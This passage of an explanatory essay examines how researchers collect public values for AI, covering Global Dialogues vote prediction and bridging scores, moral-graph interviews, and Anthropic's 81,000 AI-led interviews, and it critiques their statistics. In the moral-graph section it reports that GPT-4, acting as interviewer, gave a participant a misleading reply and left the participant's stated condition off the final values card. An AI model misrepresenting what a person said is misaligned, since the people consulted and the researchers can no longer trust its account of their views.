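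To test the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full criteria predicted the order of 75% of pairs and the core criteria 76%. They conclude that the core version preserves most of the useful signal, which is true for predicting average preferences. But each version gives a response one score for everybody, so the test could not show whether people who wanted the Islamic context lost anything when it disappeared.

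## How Global Dialogues has participants rate each other's answers

OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria but never saw anyone else's. In Global Dialogues, a survey series that CIP runs in dozens of countries, participants also vote on what other people have written. Each round is a collective dialogue, an online session in which people answer open questions in their own words and then evaluate one another's answers. (Other researchers ran the similarly named Global AI Dialogues in Nigeria, Germany and Japan.)

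According to the *Global Dialogues* page of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a small percentage of the people AI will affect make the important decisions about it, which leads to blind spots and a monoculture. CIP therefore wants to build an open, regularly updated dataset of people's values and experiences that developers can use. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. Some questions recur in every round to track change, while others come from partners such as AI companies and governments, whom CIP invites to test their "current pet hypotheses". Participants can answer the open questions freely, but CIP and its partners choose the topics.

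### Real votes and predicted votes

CIP runs the sessions on Remesh, a commercial research platform. After typing an answer, participants evaluate other people's answers in two kinds of exercise. They either say whether they agree or disagree with a single answer, or choose the better of two answers.

Participants rate only some of each other's answers because there can be too many to read. According to Remesh's *How many votes were cast on an each response?*, participants complete 15 to 20 voting exercises on a two-minute question in a live session, and usually 10 in a self-paced one. If 1,000 people each write an answer, there are a million combinations of voter and answer. Ten "agree" or "disagree" votes per person would cover 1% of them, and Remesh predicts the rest.

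Bilich, Varga and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, describe an early version of the prediction model. It gives every person a "utility" for every answer, a number that represents how much the person likes it, and converts this into a probability:

chance of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^(−utility))

The same formula, applied to the difference between two answers' utilities, gives the chance that a participant prefers one to the other. If Ana's utility is 1 for one answer and −0.5 for another, the model gives her a 73% chance of agreeing with the first and a 38% chance of agreeing with the second. The chance that she prefers the first is 82%.

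The model finds utilities that fit the recorded votes, and assumes that a few common patterns explain most of the votes. If most people who like answer 12 also like answer 40, someone who voted for answer 12 will get a high utility for answer 40 without having seen it. Streaming services recommend films in a similar way. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, added a language model so that the predictions also draw on the wording of the answers. They found that, with this addition, the number of votes needed from each person stayed the same as the group grew.

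Bilich and colleagues tested the early version of Remesh's model on 111 people, who cast about 3,000 votes per question. With around 15 votes per answer, it predicted votes it hadn't been given with 70% to 80% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often people agreed, because if they agreed with 70% of the answers, guessing "agree" every time would be right 70% of the time. The current model is probably better.

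Errors about individuals partly cancel out in the total for a group. Bilich and colleagues put the uncertainty in the share of people who agree with an answer at about 1.5 percentage points. But this is the model's own estimate, which wasn't obtained by checking against a full count, and they list badly calibrated confidence among the method's risks.

The way Remesh calculates the share may add another error. According to Remesh's *Percent Agree*, the platform counts everyone whose utility is above zero and divides by the number of people who answered the question. If 100 people each had a 55% chance of agreeing with an answer, this method would give 100% agreement, although only about 55 of them would agree if asked. Bilich and colleagues used the probabilities themselves, which would give 55%. The difference will usually be much smaller, because most answers have some clear supporters and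 some clear opponents.

Prediction is also less accurate for people with unusual combinations of views. Suppose Ben distrusts experts on vaccines but trusts them on climate change, while most people who share his view of vaccines distrust experts on both. Unless Ben votes on an answer about climate change, the model will probably predict that he distrusts climate experts too.

### Ranking answers that bridge groups

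Remesh breaks agreement down by segment, such as women, Buddhists or people over 55. Researchers can then look for answers that appeal across segments, an approach called bridging-based ranking. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) score each answer by the lowest agreement it gets in any segment. They took the idea of finding common ground from peace negotiations, where doing so often makes the harder issues easier to settle.

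Here is an invented example with three answers to a question about how an AI should handle medical disputes.

| Answer | Segment A (700 people) | Segment B (300 people) | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me what most doctors recommend" | 90% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| "Show me the evidence and let me decide" | 72% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| "Tell me what doctors won't" | 10% | 80% | 31% | 10% |

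The answer about most doctors has the most supporters, but the one about evidence has the highest bridging score. Segment B's favourite answer, "Tell me what doctors won't", comes last on both measures.

Polis groups people by how they vote and ranks statements by group-aware consensus. Konya and colleagues instead grouped people by demographics such as age, religion and political party. If two people belong to the same demographic groups, their disagreement over an answer lowers its average in those groups but doesn't count as a division between groups.

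The score also falls as researchers add segments, even if opinion is the same in all of them. Suppose 70% of people in each of 20 segments support an answer, and each segment's estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 61% by chance.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, recognised a related problem when they ran dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. A single wrong prediction for one subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide, so they added a second selection method. Finally, they asked all participants to vote on every remaining statement and counted the votes without using predictions. CIP's reports on Global Dialogues do not mention a final vote like this.

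### The policy trials of 2023

Konya, Schirch and colleagues developed their method in three trials for OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. They wanted to know whether the American public could write guidelines for how AI assistants handle medical advice, vaccine information and questions about wars.

Each trial began with 200 to 300 people, who learned about the issue, answered questions on Remesh and suggested rules. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest bridging scores into 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15 of them. Experts revised the draft, a second group of participants commented on it, and about 1,000 new people voted on the result. A trial took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 participants.

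The final guidelines had the support of 75% of voters for medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers measured, and at least 72% among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccines. These figures are high for divisive subjects. But the voters judged one finished policy with no alternative, so the result shows that most people found it acceptable, not that they would have preferred it to another.

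The early medical policy had a clause instructing the assistant to use research from "trusted sources", without defining them, so Ana and Ben could both support it. After doctors commented, the organisers added a ranking of sources that put medical societies' guidelines first, which favours Ana. Ben could have voted against the ranking at the end, but experts had still decided the meaning of a phrase the public had agreed on.

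Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the organisers' decisions and offers no direct way to settle issues without consensus. For those issues, they suggest replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals.

### Has an AI ever seemed conscious?

The first seven rounds of Global Dialogues had between 971 and 1,280 participants each, from roughly 55 to 65 countries. CIP runs a round every two months and recruits people through the website Prolific, as PRISM did. It asks both fixed and open questions, and often follows a fixed question with an open one in which people explain their answer.

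In one round, CIP asked people whether they had experienced moments when an AI seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. Of 1,023 respondents, 36.3% said yes. CIP then asked what the AI had said or done to give the impression that it "understood your emotions or seemed conscious". Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, published five of the answers with the number of participants who agreed with each.

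| Written answer | Number who agreed |
|---|---|
| "It started slowly changing its tone" | 49 |
| "The AI was able to give the feedback I expected" | 45 |
| "When he says he understands human feelings" | 39 |
| "By selecting what tasks I need" | 38 |
| "She understood exactly what I meant and gave me great suggestions" | 34 |

At least two of these answers describe a useful assistant rather than a conscious one. The fixed question joined "conscious" and "understanding" with "or", so someone who had only received good advice could truthfully answer yes. Agnew still summarises the result as a third of people having considered that AI might be conscious. Readers can see from the written answers that people meant different things by "yes", which they could not have learned from the 36.3% alone.

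The counts are harder to interpret because Agnew gives no totals. About 371 people said yes to the fixed question. If all of them answered the follow-up, the 49 counted for the answer about tone would be only 13%. But the counts may come from Highlights, a Remesh feature that shows the spread of opinion. It picks up to ten answers and counts each participant under the one they are estimated to support most. Ten groups averaging 37 people would account for all 371, which fits the published counts quite well. In that case, the 49 are only the people estimated to like that answer best, and many more may have agreed with it.

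CIP also gave people a fixed list of behaviours and asked how convincing each would be as a sign of consciousness. 58.3% found spontaneous questions convincing, 54.3% learning over time, and 36.5% statements of empathy. Agnew concludes that people judge consciousness by sophisticated behaviour rather than by what an AI says about emotions. The written answers support this less strongly, since one of the five is about an AI that claims to understand feelings and its count is similar to the others.

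Translation also makes the answers harder to interpret, because Agnew prints them all in English without naming the original languages. Since the question is about consciousness, it matters why two of the answers call the AI "he" or "she". The writers may have thought of it as a person, or they may have written in a language such as Arabic, where every noun is masculine or feminine, and a translator may have kept the gender in English.

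In *Our Approach*, Remesh lists translation among its automated tools. In the joint Israeli-Palestinian dialogue, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used Google Translate to show every answer in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They told participants about the machine translation, asked them to write clearly, and had native speakers check the final statements.

### How to share the wealth from AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran the eighth dialogue with the Windfall Trust because several politicians and companies had proposed paying the public a dividend from AI, and CIP believes the public should help decide how such schemes work. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the results from 1,041 people in 64 countries.

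Participants first chose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks, with 52% choosing a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% choosing one with a guaranteed income. In their written reasons, some who chose jobs said that work gives life purpose, stability and social connection, while others feared that people without work would turn to drink, drugs or violence. These two groups might want quite different policies. CIP found that the reasons about idleness divided people far more than the choice itself did. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income could bring "complete dullness" and violence from boredom, and reported agreement with that answer was 10% among Buddhists and 74% in Western Asia.

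The figures for Buddhists are much less certain than they look. The question asked people why they had chosen jobs, so presumably only the 541 or so who chose jobs answered it. CIP doesn't report how many of them were Buddhist. Suppose 50 were, and each completed ten exercises. If Remesh spread these evenly over 541 answers, each answer would have received about one vote from a Buddhist, and the 10% would be almost entirely a prediction. CIP lists three more statements about idleness with similarly low Buddhist agreement, but the model would probably give such similar statements similar scores anyway.

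Another pair of questions combined the open and fixed forms well. CIP asked people to define a good job in their own terms and then asked whether their current job met that definition. This let each person answer the fixed question by their own standard rather than a researcher's. Only 26.6% said yes, although 66.8% said their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world.

Elsewhere, the fixed options may have affected the results. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of participants chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better public services. CIP suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, which is consistent with 56% saying they distrust their government. People may also have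 thought a distant global fund would be bad at running a local hospital. A written follow-up could help distinguish these explanations.

The finding behind the report's title has the same limitation. When CIP asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the reason that AI draws on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data. People picked these reasons from a list, so the result doesn't show how many would have thought of shared knowledge themselves.

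### What the samples can show about regions

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, February 2026) measures how closely the Global Dialogues samples resemble the world's population. Hadfield works at CIP and Konya at Remesh, so this is a self-assessment by the project. CIP created the index because a survey of 1,000 people can look impressive even if most of them come from a few countries.

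The index divides the population into groups, such as Indian women in a certain age range, and compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population:

index = 1 − ½ × sum of the differences between the shares

If three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population but 30%, 30% and 40% of a sample, the differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The index is 0.8, so 20% of the sample would have to change groups to match the population.

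Global Dialogues averaged 0.34 for representativeness over its first seven rounds when Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together. At that score, about two-thirds of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population. The score is low partly because there are 2,699 such groups, and even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79. The World Values Survey averaged about 0.20, since each wave covered fewer countries. Global Dialogues scored much higher on broader divisions, at 0.83 for continents and 0.99 for gender.

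Researchers can correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. After weighting by country, gender and age, a typical round of Global Dialogues is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. The equivalent for the World Values Survey is 5,695.

If one region accounted for a tenth of those 189, its results would be about as precise as those from 19 people, with a margin of error of around 22 percentage points. This is a rough guide, because some regions have more participants and a better balance than others. Weighting also can't make up for groups with no participants, or correct for differences between people who join Prolific and their neighbours who don't. Rural people are especially scarce in the samples.

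Agnew's claim that Arabic-speaking regions reject AI consciousness while Southern Europe is open to it therefore needs more evidence. So does the statement that more than one in ten people "across the planet" use AI for emotional support every day. The preference for guaranteed jobs is better supported as a finding about this kind of participant, because it appeared in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America.

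The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) now describes its samples more carefully. In a reply to a reader, it called an earlier one a "stratified representative sample". In its report on the eighth dialogue, CIP warns that participants need reliable internet access, that 67% were under 35, and that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. It still presents the results as an overview of regional patterns, a stronger claim than the index supports for most single questions.

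### How much people deliberate

CIP describes Global Dialogues as structured deliberation. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, participants read other people's views, but they see only a small sample of short answers. They vote on these answers and can't reply to the writers or ask what they meant. The 2023 trials worked the same way, and Konya, Schirch and colleagues defend the lack of personal contact as a way to reduce bias.

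Ovadya (2023) advised on those trials but is more cautious in *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems*. Ovadya argues that a single round of answers and votes will "only elicit gut opinions, not considered judgments", and that important decisions also need expert evidence, time and careful moderation. Ovadya suggests asking the same people follow-up questions based on their earlier answers, and using collective dialogues to supplement deeper forms of deliberation.

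The trials offer some evidence that people changed their minds. Before and after the first two dialogues in each trial, the researchers asked whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent time giving their views may well think more highly of public input regardless of what they learned from one another.

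Voting alone can miss differences in how people understand a statement. In the Israeli-Palestinian project, Israeli participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. They worked out that "justification" meant a claim that the attack was morally right, while an "explanation" only described its causes. A vote on the original statement would have counted people who understood it in either sense, without showing which sense they had in mind.

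### Answers that few people support

An answer with little support stays in the open dataset, but a researcher who sorts a thousand answers by agreement may never reach it. Remesh's Highlights feature helps reasonably large minorities because it searches for a set of answers that includes at least one each person strongly agrees with. In the invented medical example, it would probably include "Tell me what doctors won't", which the bridging score ranks last. But it selects at most ten answers, so it usually leaves out an idea that only a handful of people support.

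CIP also looks for answers that divide segments, which is how it found the disagreement about idleness. This method works only when an answer's supporters share a religion, region or age group. If 5% of people in every segment support an answer, it neither bridges the segments nor divides them, so both searches will miss it.

As on Polis, low support can also mean that people didn't understand an answer. In Remesh's exercise, participants can only agree or disagree, so those who are confused can't even pass. A researcher who reads the answer can follow it up in the next round, but can't tell from the percentage alone that people were confused.

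### Turning the answers into tests for models

CIP wants public input to affect how developers build AI. Agnew argues that this input must therefore be fast, easy to use and connected to measures of model performance. CIP is developing tests of "digital twins", language models that simulate the answers of particular groups of people. Companies increasingly use these simulations to make decisions, so CIP wants to check how accurate they are and which communities they misrepresent. In these tests, CIP treats the Global Dialogues results as the correct answers.

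Collective Intelligence Project writers propose taking this technology further, with AI agents that would represent people's preferences and give legislators a more detailed picture of public opinion than polls do. Outsiders are already building on the data. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, more than 500 people from 30 countries took part in a competition to use it, and their entries included benchmarks and simulated user preferences. One winner used the data for a tool in which people write limericks with an AI, using words that models often misunderstand.

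A prediction test needs a correct answer that a computer can check, and percentages are the easiest to use. A model would get full marks for predicting that 36.3% of people had found an AI conscious or understanding. It would not have to predict the most informative part of the result, which was that some of them suspected a mind and others had received helpful feedback.

A test could keep more of that detail by asking the model to predict how people voted on each written answer, using only votes they actually cast. A self-paced round of 1,000 people produces about 10,000 of these votes per question. Remesh's agreement figures are mostly predictions, so a test based on them would partly measure how closely one model's predictions match another's.

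Gaps in the sample would still affect the tests. If the few participants from a country are mostly young and urban, a digital twin that accurately reflected the country's older, rural majority would score worse than one that imitated the Prolific participants.

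## Interviews conducted by language models

An interviewer can ask someone who says "Tell me the truth" what they mean by truth, which a participant reading that answer in Global Dialogues can't do. But researchers have to schedule, conduct and transcribe every interview, so they rarely do more than a few dozen. Language models make it practical to ask thousands of people follow-up questions. Projects that use them this way usually then have a model sort or summarise the conversations, which can remove the detail that the follow-up questions brought out.

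### From a conversation to a values card

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the Moral Graph Elicitation method with support from the OpenAI programme behind the 2023 policy trials. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choices and that are not merely means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you need one that is open, but may also want one where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it expresses something you care about for its own sake.

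Each interview started from a user's request to a chatbot. Participants could choose a request from a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do homework, or a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried. GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good the rule served, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants could ask for changes to the card. Of all participants, 97% got as far as a card.

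The cards can separate concepts that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards about honesty that a slider marked "honesty" would merge. One is about matching the strength of a statement to the evidence, another is about noticing how a listener could misunderstand, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

But the card is also a fixed format, and in one published transcript it left out a condition the participant had set. The participant began by calling abortion murder and quoting the commandment against killing. After several questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied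 that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since the exercise was meant to build a shared target for a model. The participant eventually agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 closed the interview without adding the condition to the card.

The card also dropped the prohibition on abortion. This was consistent with the method's purpose, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria underneath. But for this participant, "Thou shalt not kill" may have been the value itself, and a list of things to pay attention to has no obvious place for an act that is always wrong.

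The next step was to merge cards with the same meaning. Software searched for existing cards with similar lists, and a language model decided whether any of them matched. If one did, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted. The interviews with 500 people produced 85 distinct values. This is coding, but the people who gave the answers could check the label, a safeguard that PRISM lacked. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% felt well represented by the merged card.

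### Which of two values is wiser?

To connect the cards, participants judge which values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues say a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with a further concern.

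Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 picks pairs of related values and writes a short story about someone who moves from one to the other. Each participant reads three stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the character became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one that applies only in that context.

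In one story from the parenting case, a character first wants to instil discipline, then realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully. Participants agreed that this change made the character wiser. They found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph does not rank those two.

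The stories strongly influence how the values compare. To write one, GPT-4 first has to name something that both values are "really about". This suits a parent who wants discipline for the sake of achievement, but another parent may think that children owe obedience to their elders, and the story replaces that reason with a different one. Once the story presents discipline as a means to personal growth, the comparison with curiosity is mostly decided. Treating discipline this way also fits poorly with the definition of a value as something more than a means.

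Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and call for more research on this. Researchers could test for it by also writing the reverse story, about someone who learns that interest fades and discipline lasts, and seeing whether people call that character wiser. The graph from their trial contained only one small cycle, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as a sign of coherence. But if GPT-4 told most stories in only one direction, cycles would be rare whatever people believed.

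### A small moral graph

The last step ranks the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. With the usual settings, the formula is:

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (total score passed on by less wise values)

A value passes its score along its outgoing arrow, or splits the score equally among its outgoing arrows if it has several. Suppose that in one context participants judged discipline wiser than both strict rules and rewards, and curiosity wiser than discipline. Nobody judged a healthy family environment wiser or less wise than any of the other values.

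| Value | Wiser than | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting curiosity | Discipline | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 | 0.494 |
| Instilling discipline | Strict rules, rewards | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.405 |
| Strict rules | – | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Rewards | – | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Healthy family environment | – | 0.15 | 0.150 |

Discipline won two comparisons and curiosity only one, but curiosity comes first because it inherits most of discipline's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain of referrals. Unlike a count of how many people hold each value, this method therefore lets an idea that few people thought of reach the top if others recognise it as an improvement on a popular one.

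The score for a healthy family environment is harder to defend. It equals the score for strict rules, although participants judged strict rules less wise than another value and never judged the family environment less wise than anything. A value that lost a comparison can therefore score the same as one that nobody could compare. The score also depends on how many weak alternatives people happen to submit. If three participants added poor ideas that lost to the family environment, its score would rise to 0.53 and overtake curiosity's, even though nobody had compared the two.

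A participant can therefore call curiosity wiser than discipline without using a common unit or saying by how much, and the arrows may leave some pairs unranked. PageRank then puts every value in a context on a common scale by giving each a number. A developer could keep more of the original judgments by using only the arrows and accepting any value that nobody has improved on, which here means both curiosity and the family environment. Some disagreement is still lost, because each arrow needs only a majority. If 40% of readers thought the parent in the story had become more foolish, the arrow would be the same.

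### How far 500 Americans endorsed the result

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process.

The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead reports the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because people can consider their value's position fair and still prefer it to the winning value.

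For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Polis, the voting website from the Anthropic experiment, with 300 people each. The interviews did better on every question about legitimacy, including whether people trusted the process. Some of this advantage may come from giving participants a personal conversation about their lives rather than from the graph.

They also claim that the graph moves the values of people with expertise to the top. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. It rose to first place under PageRank as more comparisons came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The evidence is thin, because the 60 relevant conversations produced 20 different values, and only about 13 of the conversations (22%) produced this one. The participant with the "Religious Adherence"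 card had once expected to have an abortion too. Experience led these people to different values, and the researchers tracked only the most common one.

Participants picked cards from other cases as wise for their own about as often as they picked cards written for it (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations. The result could also mean that the cards are less specific to their context than they were meant to be, which would weaken the claim that they give a model detailed guidance.

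### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. It asked a set list of open questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. A total of 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which calls the project probably the largest qualitative study ever.

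Classifiers built on Claude then sorted the interviews, assigning each person only one category for what they most wanted from AI but an average of 2.3 categories for their concerns.

| Most wanted from AI | Share | Most common concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
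| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak governance | 14.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

Another 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted, and 6.7% mentioned existential risk. About 11% had no concerns.

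The participants were all Claude users, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, used a version of it to interview them. Anthropic didn't invite people without an account, and account holders who had stopped using Claude were probably less likely to take part. Close to half of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe. Anthropic acknowledges that active users have already found AI worthwhile, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have encouraged positive answers. The main question, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", invites personal wishes, which may partly explain why fewer than one in ten participants asked for a change in society.

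The sample is so large that, if it were random, the 18.8% for professional excellence would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But this precision applies only to Claude users who accept such invitations, so the finding that 67% of participants view AI positively is weak evidence of how other people view it.

### How follow-up questions changed the meaning of "productivity"

Many people began by saying that they wanted to be more productive. The interviewer then asked what this would make possible for them, and their answers differed. Some wanted to automate their emails so that they could spend more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". A freelancer in Japan hoped to spend less mental effort on clients' problems and read more books. Others saw productivity as a way to become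 financially independent, and some wanted to do better work.

The follow-up separated people who would all have ticked the same box for productivity, and nobody had to foresee the distinctions. If an interviewer had asked Ana and Ben how an AI should decide what is true, one reply would probably have shown how they differ.

The follow-up also steers people, because asking what productivity would enable implies that it is a means to something else. A cabinetmaker who loves doing good work for its own sake has to repeat the first answer or think of a further purpose. GPT-4 applied similar pressure in the interviews about abortion by asking what good a rule serves. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half the participants a neutral prompt, such as "Can you say more?", and comparing the two groups' final answers.

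In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object that Anthropic did not specify the instructions behind its follow-up questions. This is their most important criticism, because those questions changed what the answers meant. They also argue that an AI interviewer has no life history and can't reflect on how it affects the person it is talking to. They suggest that someone who grew up poor may discuss debt more comfortably with an interviewer from a similar background. That is plausible, but other people may speak more freely to a machine. Several of Anthropic's participants valued AI because it didn't judge them, although they had already chosen to use it.

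### What one label per person leaves out

The classifiers' categories hid some of the differences that the interviews had brought out. "Financial independence", 9.7% in the table, includes both an entrepreneur in Honduras who imagined relaxing while AI builds the wealth and people in East Asia who linked money to family duty, such as a Korean user who wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. Anthropic's team noticed the link to family duty by reading the quotations.

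Allowing only one wish per person has a large effect on the figures. Learning was the main wish of 8.4%, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit somewhere in their interview. Saving time was the main wish of 11.1%, while 50% mentioned it as a benefit. These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the main wishes would underestimate how many people care about learning or saving time. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7% when the classifiers used the answers to the question about concerns, and for 37% when they searched the whole interview. These coding choices affect the results far more than a sampling error of 0.3 points.

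The search of whole interviews did show that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A survey that made them choose between optimism and pessimism about AI companionship would have hidden these mixed feelings.

### How well models interview

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of data quality between human and AI interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer and told them which one they had. All interviews used the same chat window and the same guide, which covered times when students needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

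| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Seconds to write a question | 3 | 39 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it wrote questions quickly. The study found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but it had too few students to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Students may have skipped questions because the AI's questions became repetitive, or because people feel freer to refuse a machine. If people do feel freer to refuse, that may be good for participants even though the researcher loses some data.

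The AI was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded four interviews. Current models are far stronger and should do better. The human interviewers also lost much of their usual advantage, because they had to type and could not use tone of voice or build rapport. All the interviews were in English and none was about values, so the study can't show whether either kind of interviewer would notice that two people use a word like "fair" differently.

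Other evidence is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that speak aloud, cites studies in which generated follow-up questions led to deeper answers, but describes the quality of these questions as unclear. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI interviewers may ask shallow follow-ups and may behave inconsistently when a participant changes language. Anthropic's project could have the second problem if people switched between any of its 70 languages.

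### How well models sort and summarise

When a model codes answers, its mistakes may favour some categories and distort the results even if its average accuracy is good. For example, half the answers in a survey might be about family and half about duty. If the model correctly codes 95% of the family answers but only 70% of the duty answers, and puts each mistake in the other category, it codes 82.5% of all answers correctly but reports 62.5% for family and 37.5% for duty.

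*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo could sort people's reasons for taking part in a survey, written in German, into a ready-made set of categories. The models did better on some categories than on others, which changed the share of answers assigned to each category unless the researchers had first trained the model further for the task. Answers with no real content, which are common with open questions, were one source of difficulty.

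These models are now old, but the same check is worthwhile for new ones, especially in multilingual studies. If a classifier recognises a theme more reliably in one language than in another, the error will look like a cultural difference. Anthropic reports that 14% of people in Central Asia most wanted help with learning, compared with 8% worldwide. That contrast is based on fewer than 500 people and assumes that responses were sorted equally well in every language they used.

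Summaries raise a different problem, because they leave most things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The scores stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarise.

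For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and identified minority views in two ways. They first asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the models scored up to 0.08 lower at representing those who said yes than at representing the others, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst of the 18 models in overall quality. On how AI has changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers then used software to find opinions with unusual content, and most models also represented these less well, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04. That gap nearly vanished when the researchers picked opinions at random instead.

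The two methods mostly found different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary answers, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The software picked out answers such as one that welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. This was a category difference, because almost nobody else had connected race with trade.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48). The model may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, which would make the summaries look less fair than they are. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will also say less about rare views. That is acceptable for a minister who wants to know what most people think, but a researcher looking for missing concepts needs rare views such as the answer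 about race.

According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), summaries can cover minority views better when the model first works out how often each opinion occurs, though this works less reliably in small models. The paper proposes an explicit method for combining conflicting beliefs, so that the treatment of a minority view does not depend on how the model writes the summary.

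### When people judge a model's account of their values

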